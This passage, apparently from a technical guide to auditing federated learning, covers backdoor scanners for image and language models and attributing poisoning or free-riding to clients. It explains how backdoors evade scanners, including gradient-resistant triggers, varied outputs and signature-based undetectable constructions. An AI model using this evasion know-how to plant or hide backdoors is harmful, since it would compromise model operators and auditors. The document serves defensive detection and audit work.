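$$p = 1 - G(\mu^*)^{K-1} .$$

The scanner flags the model if $p$ is below a chosen level such as 5%. Suppose there are ten classes and the fitted distribution gives any single class a 1% chance of exceeding the largest margin. Then $p = 1 - 0.99^9$, or about 8.6%, so the scanner doesn't flag the model.

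### Results on image models

Published detection rates depend heavily on how much poisoned data the attacker used. Yang and colleagues tested five existing scanners against attacks using the least poisoning that still worked. For each attack, they trained ten backdoored models and ten clean ones for comparison, and scanned each model five times. They counted a detection only if the scanner also named the correct target class.

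Yang and colleagues also developed an improvement, class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), to deal with classes that score highly simply because they are distinctive. Consider a linear classifier that scores an input $x$ for class $k$ as $w_k \cdot x$, where $w_k$ is a weighted sum of that class's training examples. If the scanner may only use inputs at right angles to clean examples of class $k$, every clean class scores zero. The target class can still have a positive score, because its weights also include poisoned examples made from other classes. In a deep network, CSO applies this idea to the features in the last convolutional layer, and penalises similarity to the class's normal features instead of forbidding it.

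The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a small patch trigger. Poisoned examples relabelled as the target class make up 0.1% of the training data. In the last two columns, the trigger works on only one source class. In the "mixed labels" attack, the attacker also adds the trigger to images of other classes and leaves their labels correct, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger on those images.

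| Scanner | Clean images per class | False alarms | Detected, all source classes | Detected, one source class | Detected, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 28% | 90% | 94% | 48% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 10 | 30% | 100% | 90% | 66% |
| PT-RED | 100 | 38% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| UNICORN | 10 | 48% | 54% | 80% | 56% |
| BTI-DBF | 250 | 100% | 72% | 84% | 60% |
| MMBD | 0 | 14% | 82% | 66% | 40% |
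| MMBD with CSO | 10 | 4% | 92% | 96% | 70% |

MMBD with CSO performs best overall, though its false alarm rate rises to 14% on a traffic-sign dataset and 12% on a subset of TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse gives false alarms on 38% and 90% of scans of clean models on those datasets, respectively. These rates come from only ten clean models per dataset, so they could be quite different for other models.

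Low poisoning rates explain some of the poor results. UNICORN reports 95% detection when 5% of the data was poisoned, but Yang and colleagues found that it detected only 54% at 0.1%. The lower rate seems more relevant to a federated run. If 100 clients hold equal amounts of data, 0.1% of the total is a tenth of one client's data. However, Yang and colleagues trained their models centrally, and a malicious client in a federated run can also scale up its update to give its data more weight.

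Other recent results vary just as much. In a small test with three trigger patterns, *CLIP-Inspector* distinguished clean from poisoned models in every case. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports a true positive rate of 94% on ten poisoned and ten clean networks, but a false positive rate of 50%. It interprets the false positives as backdoors that the clean networks had acquired by accident, but that explanation wouldn't help an auditor determine whether someone had planted a backdoor.

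In a larger comparison, the TrojAI programme, independent evaluators ran research teams' scanners on models that the teams had not seen. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a scanner scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In five rounds of image classification, the best trigger reconstruction methods reached between 0.86 and 0.93. The teams tuned their scanners for each round, and the evaluators found that many were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. An auditor with a single federated model should therefore expect lower performance.

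### Results on language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because words can't be adjusted gradually like pixels, and the number of possible phrases is enormous. BAIT, a method from the TrojAI programme, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead. It adds each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary to the end of a set of ordinary prompts and checks what the model would write next. If the addition begins the attacker's sentence, the model continues that sentence with unusually high probability whatever the prompt was. BAIT follows the most likely continuations and flags the model if one has a high enough average probability.

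Reese and colleagues report that BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. BAIT also scored 1.00 in both versions of a TrojAI round on language models. The attacks in these tests made the model produce a fixed sentence. BAIT has much less to find when a backdoor's output varies, as with one that causes subtly insecure code in many forms.

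Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on models memorising poisoned training examples. It has the model generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce fragments of those examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because so few clean models were tested, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. On a task where the backdoor produced varied insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

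This approach depends on the trigger being a phrase the model can memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive style of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

If the federated run fine-tuned a known starting model, the auditor can also examine how the parameters changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses this method. Two of six clean models crossed the detection threshold only because their developers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. Clients in a federated run may train for different numbers of steps or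 with different settings, so an auditor using this method would need clean comparison models trained in the same way.

### Why a clean scan doesn't clear the model

The scanner may have searched for the wrong kind of trigger. Trigger reconstruction usually assumes a small, consistent change that works on most images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that a natural-looking reflection can change many pixels slightly, so Neural Cleanse may reconstruct the trigger but not flag it because it is too large. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, no scanner detected more than 24% of cases when the backdoor subtly warped images of one source class. An attacker can also require two triggers at once, such as a pattern in an image and a word in the accompanying question. TrojAI researchers raised the AUC for such attacks from 0.6 to 0.92 by searching for both triggers together, but they had to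 know that an attack might combine them.

Some attacks are designed to defeat trigger reconstruction, which starts from a guess at the trigger and improves it in small steps. This is easier if the model also responds to an incomplete or slightly wrong version of the trigger. In the GRASP attack, also from the TrojAI programme, the attacker trains the model so that these steps no longer lead to the trigger. The trigger still works, but scanners that rely on gradual adjustment miss it.

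*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable to any auditor with realistic computing power. Its first construction adds a check to an existing model, which then gives the attacker's answer whenever one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. Nobody can feasibly forge the signature without the secret key, so an auditor who can only send inputs to the model won't find one where its output differs from the honest version's. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. However, an auditor with access to the parameters might notice the added check.

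The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can see every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a narrower group of models, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The attacker replaces these numbers with others that contain a backdoor but look random to any efficient test. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. In both constructions, the attacker controls the training of the whole model. A client that sends one of ten updates in a round lacks that control, so the proofs are more relevant to a dishonest server.

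A backdoor can also fade as training continues. If the attacker last took part in round 40 of the example run, the other clients trained for 60 more rounds, and their updates may have partly or completely overwritten the backdoor. A clean scan of the final model doesn't show whether the model had a backdoor after round 40, which matters if the operator was already using it then.

It's less clear how well scanners detect a backdoor that has only partly faded. Reese and colleagues describe tests on models whose backdoors were weak from the start. For models that answer questions about a text, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. For larger language models, the four best scanners all had a perfect AUC on strong backdoors, but the worst of the four did little better than guessing on 12 models with weaker ones.

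### Why a positive scan can be wrong

A scanner measures how easily the model can be pushed towards a class. An attack can make this easier, but so can unbalanced data. If most of the training examples belong to one class, a model can do well by choosing that class whenever it is unsure. A small patch that only hides the important part of an image may then be enough to make the model choose that class.

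Distinctive features have a similar effect. *Pick your Poison* shows an example from the image dataset CIFAR-10 in which the "trigger" that Neural Cleanse reconstructed resembled an airplane, and pasting it onto other pictures made the model classify them as airplanes. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that sorts aerial photographs. If most schools in its training data have playing fields and most military bases don't, a playing field on a base could make the model call it a school. An enemy could exploit this weakness without having interfered with the training.

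An auditor can check whether a reconstructed trigger consists of a class's normal features. Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, looks for a small set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, A and B. Giving these neurons the values they have for B makes the model classify images of A as B, and vice versa. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons through which the suspected trigger works. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger is probably natural. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

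The best comparison is with clean models that resemble the suspect one. The auditor could train several on public data with the same code, the same number of classes and a similar imbalance, then scan them all. If two out of ten produce an index as high as the suspect model's, that index is weak evidence of poisoning. The auditor should also test the reconstructed trigger on images not used in the search, and repeat the search from different starting points. How strongly a positive result supports poisoning also depends on how common poisoning is.

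### From a trigger to a client

A convincing positive result can give the auditor the target class, an approximate trigger and the group of inputs the trigger affects. The auditor can compare these with what is known about the clients' data, such as a hospital's specialty, its equipment or the number of examples it claims for each diagnosis. If the trigger looks like a mark that only one hospital's scanners print on their images, that hospital deserves a closer look. It may have planted the backdoor, but it may also have honestly supplied images in which the mark happened to coincide with one diagnosis, or someone else could have copied the mark.

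The target class is the most tempting clue and often the least useful one. To see why, suppose that only the last layer of the model is being trained, and let $h(x)$ be the list of features that the earlier layers compute from an input $x$. Training for one step on an example $x_i$ labelled with the target class $t$ directly raises the model's score for $t$ on a triggered input $x$ by

$$\eta\,(1-p_i)\; h(x_i)\cdot h(x) ,$$

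where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_i$ is the probability that the model already gives to $t$ for $x_i$. The formula is the same for an honest example of the target class and for a poisoned one. The only differences are in $p_i$ and in how much the example's features overlap with those of the triggered input.

If $p_i$ is the same for all examples, 1,000 honest examples with an overlap of 0.1 raise the score as much as 100 poisoned examples with an overlap of 1. A hospital that treats many patients with the target disease can therefore appear to have contributed as much to the backdoor as the attacker did. Jia and colleagues need saved updates to distinguish the hospital from the attacker.

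The attacker may not have any genuine examples of the target class, since it can add the trigger to images of other classes and relabel them. Suppose that in the example run, 15 of the 100 clients are hospitals specialising in the target disease. Matching the target class to client profiles would put all 15 under suspicion, but the attacker could be a general hospital with no cases of the disease. If the backdoor works on only one source class, the auditor should check which clients had images of that class to relabel. This can be a better clue, although a client could also have generated the images artificially.

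## Narrowing the suspects with participation and per-round records

Matching a backdoor to the clients' data can put a hospital under suspicion merely because of the patients it treats. If the server recorded the model's accuracy after every round, the auditor can instead use the participation log to check whether the model tends to improve less when a particular client takes part.

### Explaining each round by who took part

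In a small example run with four clients, two take part in each round. The model starts with 50% accuracy on the server's test data.

| Round | Clients | Accuracy afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 60% | +10 |
| 2 | C, D | 62% | +2 |
| 3 | A, C | 68% | +6 |
| 4 | B, D | 67% | −1 |
| 5 | B, C | 70% | +3 |
| 6 | A, D | 71% | +1 |

Accuracy rose by only 2 points in total over D's three rounds, compared with 17 points over A's. But a client can also look bad because of its partners, so the auditor has to estimate all the clients' effects together. Let $v_r$ be the change in accuracy in round $r$, $P$ the participation matrix, and $u_i$ the amount that client $i$ typically adds to the change. Then

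$$v_r = \sum_i P_{r,i}\,u_i + e_r ,$$

where $e_r$ is whatever the clients' typical effects don't explain. Pejó and colleagues describe the problem in this form. The least-squares solution makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

$$\hat{u} = (P^\top P)^{-1} P^\top v .$$

$P^\top v$ lists the total change over each client's rounds, and $(P^\top P)^{-1}$ corrects for which other clients took part in those rounds. In the small run, the estimated effects are 5 for A, 2.5 for B, 2 for C and −2.5 for D, so D appears to be the only client that made the model worse.

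This calculation treats all rounds as otherwise alike, but they rarely are. Models learn fastest at the start, so the calculation credited A and B with a 10-point gain that any two clients might have achieved in round 1. The auditor could instead assume that two typical clients would have gained 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 points in the six rounds, and apply the regression to the differences between the actual gains and these figures. D would still rank last, but C would now rank above B.

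### When the log cannot separate clients

The equation therefore needs a baseline $b_r$, the improvement that round $r$ would have brought regardless of who took part. What the auditor can learn depends on this baseline and on the rank of $P$, the number of linearly independent columns.

If every client takes part in every round, as with Flower's defaults, the rank of $P$ is one. The matrix $P^\top P$ then has no inverse, and the auditor can estimate only the sum of all the clients' effects. Two clients that always take part together have identical columns, so the auditor can estimate only their combined effect. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) uses this limit to protect privacy. Its server always selects clients in fixed batches, so that nobody can work out more than a batch's total.

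If $K$ clients take part in every round and the baseline is constant but unknown, the auditor can determine only the differences between clients' effects from the record. Adding 1 to every client's effect and subtracting $K$ from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged. In the small run, the auditor can tell that D's effect is 7.5 points below A's, but not whether D damaged the model or merely helped less than the others. If most of the clients were malicious, the honest minority would stand out instead.

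If the auditor allows a separate, unrestricted baseline for every round, they cannot identify any client's effect from the record, because setting each $b_r$ equal to $v_r$ and every client's effect to zero fits the data perfectly. The auditor must therefore assume that the baseline follows a smooth curve, for instance by estimating it from the average change in several rounds on either side. They should also check the run's settings for anything that would make the curve jump, such as a scheduled cut in the learning rate.

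Random selection usually varies the groups enough to avoid identical columns. So and colleagues prove that if the server picks a fixed proportion of $N$ clients at random in each round, the probability that the matrix has full rank after $N$ rounds approaches 1 exponentially fast as $N$ grows. They also give a formula for when the server includes each client independently. With 100 clients, 100 rounds and a 10% chance of inclusion, the formula gives a probability of full rank of about 99.5%.

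Even with full rank, the example run has too few rounds for the full regression, which needs several times as many rounds as clients. One constant baseline and 99 differences between clients make 100 unknowns, which can fit 100 changes in accuracy perfectly even if those changes are pure noise. With fewer rounds than clients, infinitely many sets of effects fit perfectly. Software may still return one, usually the set with the smallest sum of squares, but that choice is a mathematical convention and gives no reason to suspect any client.

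### Scoring clients with Quality Inference

Pejó and colleagues avoid estimating a baseline by using three simple rules, in a method they call Quality Inference:

- *The Good*: if a round improves the model more than the previous round did, each client in it gains a point.
- *The Bad*: if a round improves the model less than the next round does, each client in it loses a point.
- *The Ugly*: if accuracy falls in a round, each client in it loses a point.

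Each training round normally improves the model less than the one before. A round that improves it more suggests either that its own clients have good data or that the previous round's clients had bad data.

In the small run, round 3 improved the model more than round 2, so A and C gain a point while C and D lose one. Accuracy fell in round 4, so B and D each lose a point. Round 5 was better than round 4, so B and C gain a point and B and D lose another. The final scores are 1 for A, −1 for B, 1 for C and −3 for D.

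The rules ignore the large gain in round 1, which had distorted the regression. However, B's negative score comes entirely from the round it shared with D. Any method that scores whole groups has this weakness. *SMTFL* (2025) proposes moving the members of a suspicious group into different groups in later rounds, but an auditor who arrives after training has to rely on the groups the server happened to select.

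Pejó and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each dataset they trained two small neural networks, one of them convolutional. The server picked 2 of 5 clients, 5 of 25, or 10 of 100 in each round. Training lasted 100 rounds, and they repeated every experiment ten times. Their largest setting matches the example run. All clients had IID data.

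In the main experiment, the researchers replaced a share of each client's labels with random ones, ranging from all for the worst client to none for the best. Quality Inference ranked the clients better than chance in all 12 combinations, though less accurately when there were more clients.

They then restored the correct labels and had one or more clients misbehave by computing an honest update and sending its exact opposite. With five clients, a single attacker scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average, which makes it easy to find. With 100 clients, the reported gap was only 1.4 to 5.0 points, although the scores in their table imply up to 5.7.

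Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If the changes in accuracy were independent noise, scores for clients with ten rounds would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 under the first two rules. Among 100 honest clients, about 3 would then score at least 5 points below average, and nearly 30 at least 1.4 points below. An auditor who accused the lowest-scoring client would often accuse the wrong one.

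The method did even worse on free-riders, which sent an update of zero. A single free-rider among 100 clients scored better than the honest average in two of the four combinations of dataset and network. Checking clients' reply times and how much data they claim to have is a more promising way to detect free-riders.

An auditor also can't judge a suspect against the published scores. The first two rules add and remove equal numbers of points, so only the third changes the total. With 10 of 100 clients taking part in each of 100 rounds, that rule can lower the average score by at most 10 points. Yet in one combination, the reported honest average was −10.18 and the attacker's score was even lower, so the experiments must have differed from the printed description. To find out what scores honest clients would get, the auditor should simulate the run with public data and their own implementation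 of the rules.

### Choosing a metric from the log

Quality Inference and the regression can both work from logged numbers, without saved models or updates, but the server must have measured the accuracy or loss of each new global model on suitable held-out data. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent these measurements, because the server can evaluate the global model without seeing individual updates.

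An average of metrics reported by the participating clients is not a good substitute, even if they all report honestly. A hospital with difficult cases will report low accuracy, which lowers the average whenever it takes part. The hospital would then look harmful in the regression, even if its updates improved the model.

The test data should include the kinds of cases that honest clients contribute. If only one hospital treats a rare disease and the test set contains no examples of it, that hospital's updates may seem useless or slightly harmful. With non-IID data, a low score can reflect a mismatch between the client's data and the test set. Pejó and colleagues' experiments do not show how often this happens, because their clients' data differed only in the share of wrong labels.

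A small test set also adds noise. If 4% of test images change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between consecutive rounds, the measured change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.2 points with 10,000. A log that rounds accuracy to the nearest percent will also hide most of one client's effect. If the server recorded the loss as well, it is usually the better measure, because it reflects changes in the model's confidence even when no answers change.

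### How large an effect the auditor can detect

For a run as short as the example, comparing one client at a time works better than the full regression. The auditor subtracts the smooth baseline from each round's change in accuracy, then compares each client's average remainder in the rounds it joined with the average in the other rounds. The other clients' effects become part of the noise.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the round-to-round noise. A client that appears in 10 of the 100 rounds has an estimated effect with a standard error of

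$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{90}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\sigma .$$

If the auditor had suspected this client beforehand, an estimate 1.64 standard errors below zero would be significant at the 5% level. But if they test all 100 clients, about five innocent ones will cross that threshold by chance. Even if every client is honest, the lowest estimate will typically be about 2.5 standard errors below zero.

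Dividing the 5% by the number of clients keeps the chance of flagging even one innocent client below 5%. Each test then has a false positive rate of 0.05%, so a client is flagged only if its estimate is at least 3.29 standard errors below zero, or about $1.1\sigma$. A client whose true effect is that large will be flagged only half the time, because its estimate is as likely to be too small as too large. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect must be about $1.4\sigma$.

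| Rounds in the run | Rounds with the client | Standard error | Threshold after correction | Effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.51σ | 1.7σ | 2.1σ |
| 100 | 10 | 0.33σ | 1.1σ | 1.4σ |
| 100 | 16 | 0.27σ | 0.90σ | 1.1σ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.11σ | 0.35σ | 0.44σ |

If the noise is half a percentage point, a client in the 100-round run must lower accuracy by about 0.55 points each time it takes part, or 5.5 points over its ten rounds, to cross the threshold. The operator would probably notice a drop that large without any statistics, unless the other clients repair the damage between those rounds. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the threshold falls to about 0.17 points per round. That run also has enough rounds for the full regression, which corrects for the other clients' effects and increases the standard error by only about 5%.

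These figures assume that the noise is independent and equally large in every round. But noise is often larger at the start, and a recovery after a bad round can make the next clients look unusually good. A permutation test avoids assuming a particular distribution for the noise. The auditor keeps the participation matrix fixed, randomly reassigns the accuracy changes among rounds, and records how bad the worst-looking client appears. After several thousand repetitions, the auditor checks whether the real suspect looks worse than the worst client in 95% of them. If the noise differs between early and late rounds, the auditor should shuffle the two groups separately. If bad rounds tend to bring recoveries, the auditor should shuffle blocks of consecutive rounds.

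An attacker can defeat the test by attacking only occasionally. If it damages the model in only 2 of its 10 rounds, its average effect is a fifth of what it would be if it attacked in all of them. The auditor can still examine individual rounds in which accuracy fell sharply, but one such round narrows the suspects only to the ten clients that took part.

### Why a backdoor doesn't appear in the accuracy log

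The server's ordinary test set contains no triggered inputs, so accuracy can improve as much in rounds where an attacker plants a backdoor as in other rounds. The attacker's effect in the regression is then zero, so running more rounds won't help identify the attacker.

An attacker may leave a weak trace in the accuracy log if it scales up its update so much that it also disturbs the model's performance on its main task, though honest clients with unusual data can cause similar disturbances. An accuracy log with no suspicious pattern is therefore no evidence that a run was free of backdoors.

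### What saved global models would add

If the server saved the global model after every round and the auditor has found the trigger, the auditor can measure how often the trigger works on each saved model. The accuracy log doesn't include this success rate. The auditor can use it in place of accuracy in the regression, and look for rounds in which it suddenly rises.

Suppose the success rate in the example run jumps in one round, fades as other clients train, and jumps again when the attacker returns. Each jump limits the suspects to the ten clients in that round. If a single attacker caused the jumps, on average about 0.8 innocent clients will have taken part in both rounds, and a third jump lowers that average to about 0.07. Three clear jumps could therefore be enough to identify the attacker. If several attackers took turns, however, perhaps no client took part in all three rounds, or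 the only one that did is innocent. To test for this, the auditor can check whether the success rate also jumped in the suspect's other rounds.

So and colleagues show that the average updates, which the auditor can calculate from the saved models, can reveal what individual clients sent. If clients 1 and 2 take part in one round, 2 and 3 in the next, and 1 and 3 in a third, and each client sends the same thing each time, the three sums determine what each one sent. In an experiment with 40 clients, 8 of them in each round, they applied least squares to 40 consecutive rounds late in training, when the model was hardly changing. They recovered the clients' local models with an average squared error of 0.17% of the model's squared length.

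The reconstruction error is about 4% of the model's length, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Late in training on IID data, all the local models are close to the global model, so the global model itself might be nearly as good an estimate. The auditor cares about the small differences between local models, which the reconstruction may not recover reliably.

Kerkouche and colleagues get better results by estimating a single score for each client instead of its entire update. For each round, their method, PROLIN, starts from the saved global model and uses auxiliary data similar to the clients' data to compute both honest updates and updates poisoned with the suspected attack. It then trains a classifier that assigns a weight to every parameter and adds up the weighted changes to give each update a score, $g_r$.

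Adding up the clients' updates also adds up their scores. If $\Delta_i$ is the update from client $i$, then

$$g_r\Big(\sum_i P_{r,i}\,\Delta_i\Big) = \sum_i P_{r,i}\, g_r(\Delta_i) .$$

PROLIN can therefore calculate the left-hand side from the saved models and estimate each client's average score by ridge regression, which penalises large estimates to reduce the effect of noise. The regression gives more weight to rounds in which the classifier separates honest from poisoned updates well. PROLIN then searches for the division of clients into honest and malicious that best fits the scores.

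Kerkouche and colleagues tested PROLIN on runs with 50 clients, 5 of them malicious. The server picked 10 clients in each of 300 rounds. Some attackers reversed their honest updates, as in the experiments of Pejó and colleagues, while others trained the model to increase its error. The F1 score used to measure performance combines the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that are flagged. For these attacks on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, PROLIN reached an F1 score of 0.8 after 80 to 100 rounds. Finding four of the five attackers and flagging one innocent client, for example, would give that score.

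The method generally needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients, so the example run is probably too short for it. Having more clients also makes the problem harder. With five attackers that trained to increase the error, the F1 score for reconstructing whole updates fell from 100% with 50 clients to 69% with 100 and 21% with 200, while PROLIN's performance declined less.

These tests also favoured the auditor in other ways. The clients had IID data and equally large datasets, the malicious ones poisoned every update, and the classifier had learned from examples of the same attack. Kerkouche and colleagues left backdoors to future work and warned that an attacker who knows the classifier could evade it by attacking irregularly. An auditor who has reconstructed a trigger could use it to make backdoored updates and train the classifier on them, but would first have to show that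 this works in simulated runs.

The participation log is sometimes missing even when the saved models survive. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs it from the sum of the updates in each round and from counts of how often each client trained, such as three times in rounds 1 to 10. If each client sends roughly the same update every time, only certain patterns of participation can explain the sums, and the counts help to identify which pattern belongs to which client.

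With 100 clients and 200 rounds, the method recovered the entire matrix in most tests, though only 6% of it in the worst one. In these experiments, unlike in normal training, the server kept the global model fixed so that the clients' updates would stay similar. The method also needs more rounds than clients. With 100 of each, as in the example run, the sums would be compatible with any pattern of participation.

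### Finding accounts run by the same party

An attacker with ten accounts can divide the damage among them so that none stands out. The auditor may be able to link these accounts using account and network records. One way is to draw a graph that connects each account to the addresses, certificates, contact details and devices it used, then look for groups of accounts that share several of these.

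Timing can strengthen such a link. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system which groups accounts that repeatedly take similar actions at around the same time. But in a federated run, the server decides when clients train, so taking part in the same rounds is not suspicious. The auditor should compare the timing of actions that the clients' operators choose, such as registering, connecting, going offline and updating software.

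Accounts can look alike for many innocent reasons. In *One IP address, many users*, a Cloudflare article, Giotsas and Fayed explain that a single IPv4 address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users. Internet providers place many customers behind one address, and VPNs and proxies have a similar effect. Several hospitals may also share a regional network or cloud provider, or employ the same contractor, who registers them all on one afternoon and installs identical software. A shared certificate is harder to explain, since each client should normally have its own, but a careless administrator could have copied it.

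Even specialised systems flag accounts that investigators can't confirm as malicious. *TrollMagnifier Detecting State Sponsored Troll Accounts on Reddit* describes a detector that learned from 335 known troll accounts and flagged 1,248 suspects. Further analysis found signs of malicious control in 66% of them. The rest may include both ordinary users and trolls who left fewer traces. The auditor of a federated run is usually in a weaker position because they have no confirmed malicious clients to learn from.

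Linking accounts is still worthwhile because it makes the participation test much more sensitive. Suppose the records connect ten accounts in the example run. The auditor counts how many took part in each round and checks whether accuracy improves less when the count is higher. The standard error of the effect per account falls from $0.33\sigma$ to about $0.11\sigma$. The auditor also tests only one group, so they don't need to correct for 100 clients, and the threshold falls from $1.1\sigma$ to about $0.18\sigma$.

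This works only if the auditor chooses the group before looking at its effect on accuracy. If they start with the ten worst-scoring accounts and then look for a connection, they will probably find a shared provider or software version, and the lower threshold will no longer be valid. A genuine link proves only that the same party controls the accounts. A hospital group may openly run one client for each of its sites, and if every site uses the same faulty type of scanner, the clients' updates could harm the model without anyone intending it.

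## Finding clients that contributed nothing

A free-rider leaves the model roughly as good as the other clients made it, so tests for damage tend to miss free-riders. Quality Inference even scored some of them above the average honest client. The auditor needs evidence about the client's work: whether the client had enough time to train, whether the model learned from the client's data, or whether the model contains a mark that the client planted during training.

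### How free-riders avoid notice

The simplest free-rider returns the model it received. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) call this plain free-riding in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*. A server that inspects individual updates can detect it immediately because the update is exactly zero, but secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server.

A more careful free-rider adds random noise to the model so that its update resembles the result of honest training. In Fraboni and colleagues' experiments, the free-riders had no data. They set the amount of noise based on how much the global model changed in the first round, then reduced it in later rounds because honest updates also tend to shrink.

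A free-rider can also copy the latest change to the global model. If it received $w_{t-1}$ in the previous round and $w_t$ in this one, it sends $w_t - w_{t-1}$ as its own update. The model recently improved in this direction, so the copied update looks more like training than pure noise does. Several free-riders that do this would send identical updates, so they usually add a little noise.

Some clients train honestly at first and stop later, perhaps because their costs have risen. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that these clients can defeat a detector that adds up evidence over the whole run. In one test, 30% of the clients trained for two rounds and then copied the latest global change. On handwritten digits, the older detector reached an average F1 score of only about 0.2. Nakamura's own method judges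 each round separately and averages at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. However, it requires every client to submit its parameters in each round, along with a table showing which parameters changed most during training, and an auditor who arrives afterwards has neither.

Other clients do train, but on far less data than they claim. If a client claims 10,000 examples and uses 500, its update is genuine but gets 20 times the weight it should. Nakamura gives all clients equal weight because a server can rarely verify the dataset sizes they report.

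### Why the final model looks the same

Suppose training with only the honest clients would settle at parameters $w^*$, where averaging the models they return no longer changes the global model. A plain free-rider returns the model it receives, so at $w^*$ it returns $w^*$ and the average stays the same. The run therefore settles at $w^*$ with or without the free-rider, but takes longer with it.

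A model with one parameter shows how much longer. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the model and its final value in round $t$. Suppose the honest clients on their own would shrink this distance to a fraction $\eta$ in each round, and free-riders account for a share $q$ of the claimed data. Then

$$d_{t+1} = \big[(1-q)\,\eta + q\big]\, d_t .$$

If the honest clients halve the distance in every round, they remove 99% of it in about 7 rounds. Free-riders with 10% of the claimed data raise that to about 8 rounds, and free-riders with 50% raise it to about 16. In a run of 100 rounds, the difference would disappear long before the end.

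Fraboni and colleagues prove a more general result for FedAvg and for FedProx, a variant that discourages local models from moving far from the global one. The expected difference between the models trained with and without free-riders tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if the free-riders add noise. The proof assumes that honest training converges, that each client's loss is roughly quadratic around its minimum, and that the randomness in each client's training stays about the same within a round.

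Free-riders may still raise or lower the noise in the final model. Suppose nine honest clients and one free-rider take part in every round with equal weight, the honest clients again halve the distance, and the noise in each honest update has variance $\rho^2$. After many rounds, the parameter's variance is $0.129\rho^2$ with a plain free-rider, $0.143\rho^2$ with one that adds as much noise as an honest client, and $0.148\rho^2$ with no free-rider. An auditor couldn't distinguish these cases from a single final model.

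In this example, a plain free-rider makes the model less noisy, because averaging in the old model smooths out each round's fluctuations. Fraboni and colleagues conclude that the variance of the difference between the two runs always grows with the amount of data the free-riders claim, but their formula appears to omit this smoothing. Their conclusion does hold for the noise that disguised free-riders add. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat an unusually noisy model as a sign of free-riding.

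Slow training is a possible sign of free-riders. In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier with ten clients and found that it learned more slowly when one, three or five of them were free-riders. An auditor might see this slowdown in the accuracy log, but a low learning rate or difficult data would look the same, and the log wouldn't show which clients were responsible.

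The theory compares the run with one without the free-riders, but that run may be much worse than one in which they had trained. If the only hospital with cases of a rare disease never trained on them, the final model will probably be bad at recognising that disease. The auditor then has a reason to ask the hospital for its records, though the hospital could also have trained on its cases and the model failed to learn from so few.

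### Checking whether there was time to train

If the server logged when it sent each task and when the reply arrived, the auditor can calculate whether the client had time to do the work. Let $n$ be the number of examples the client claims, $E$ the number of passes over them, called epochs, and $s$ the number of examples its hardware can process per second. An honest client needs at least

$$T_{\min} = T_{\text{transfer}} + \frac{nE}{s},$$

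where $T_{\text{transfer}}$ is the time to download the model and upload the result.

Suppose a hospital claims 10,000 images and the run is set to five epochs. The auditor runs the training code on the type of graphics card the hospital says it used, and measures 2,000 images per second. Training should therefore take 25 seconds. The model is 100 megabytes, so at 100 megabits per second it takes 8 seconds to transfer in each direction, and the hospital needs at least 41 seconds to reply. The table shows how many images the hospital could have used if it replied sooner.

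| Logged turnaround | Time left for training | Most images it could have used | Share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 2 seconds | 800 | 8% |
| 26 seconds | 10 seconds | 4,000 | 40% |
| 41 seconds | 25 seconds | 10,000 | 100% |

These limits depend on the assumed connection speed and hardware. If the hospital's connection was twice as fast, an 18-second turnaround left 10 seconds for training, enough for 4,000 images. If the hospital had eight cards, it could have trained on all 10,000 images in about 3 seconds. The auditor should therefore assume the fastest connection and hardware the client could plausibly have had, and not accuse a client over a shortfall that such equipment would explain.

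The auditor can also calculate a minimum training time that holds however efficient the software is. If training on one image once takes 3 billion arithmetic operations, training on 10,000 images for five epochs takes 150 trillion. A card with a maximum speed of 20 trillion operations per second needs at least 7.5 seconds to do that.

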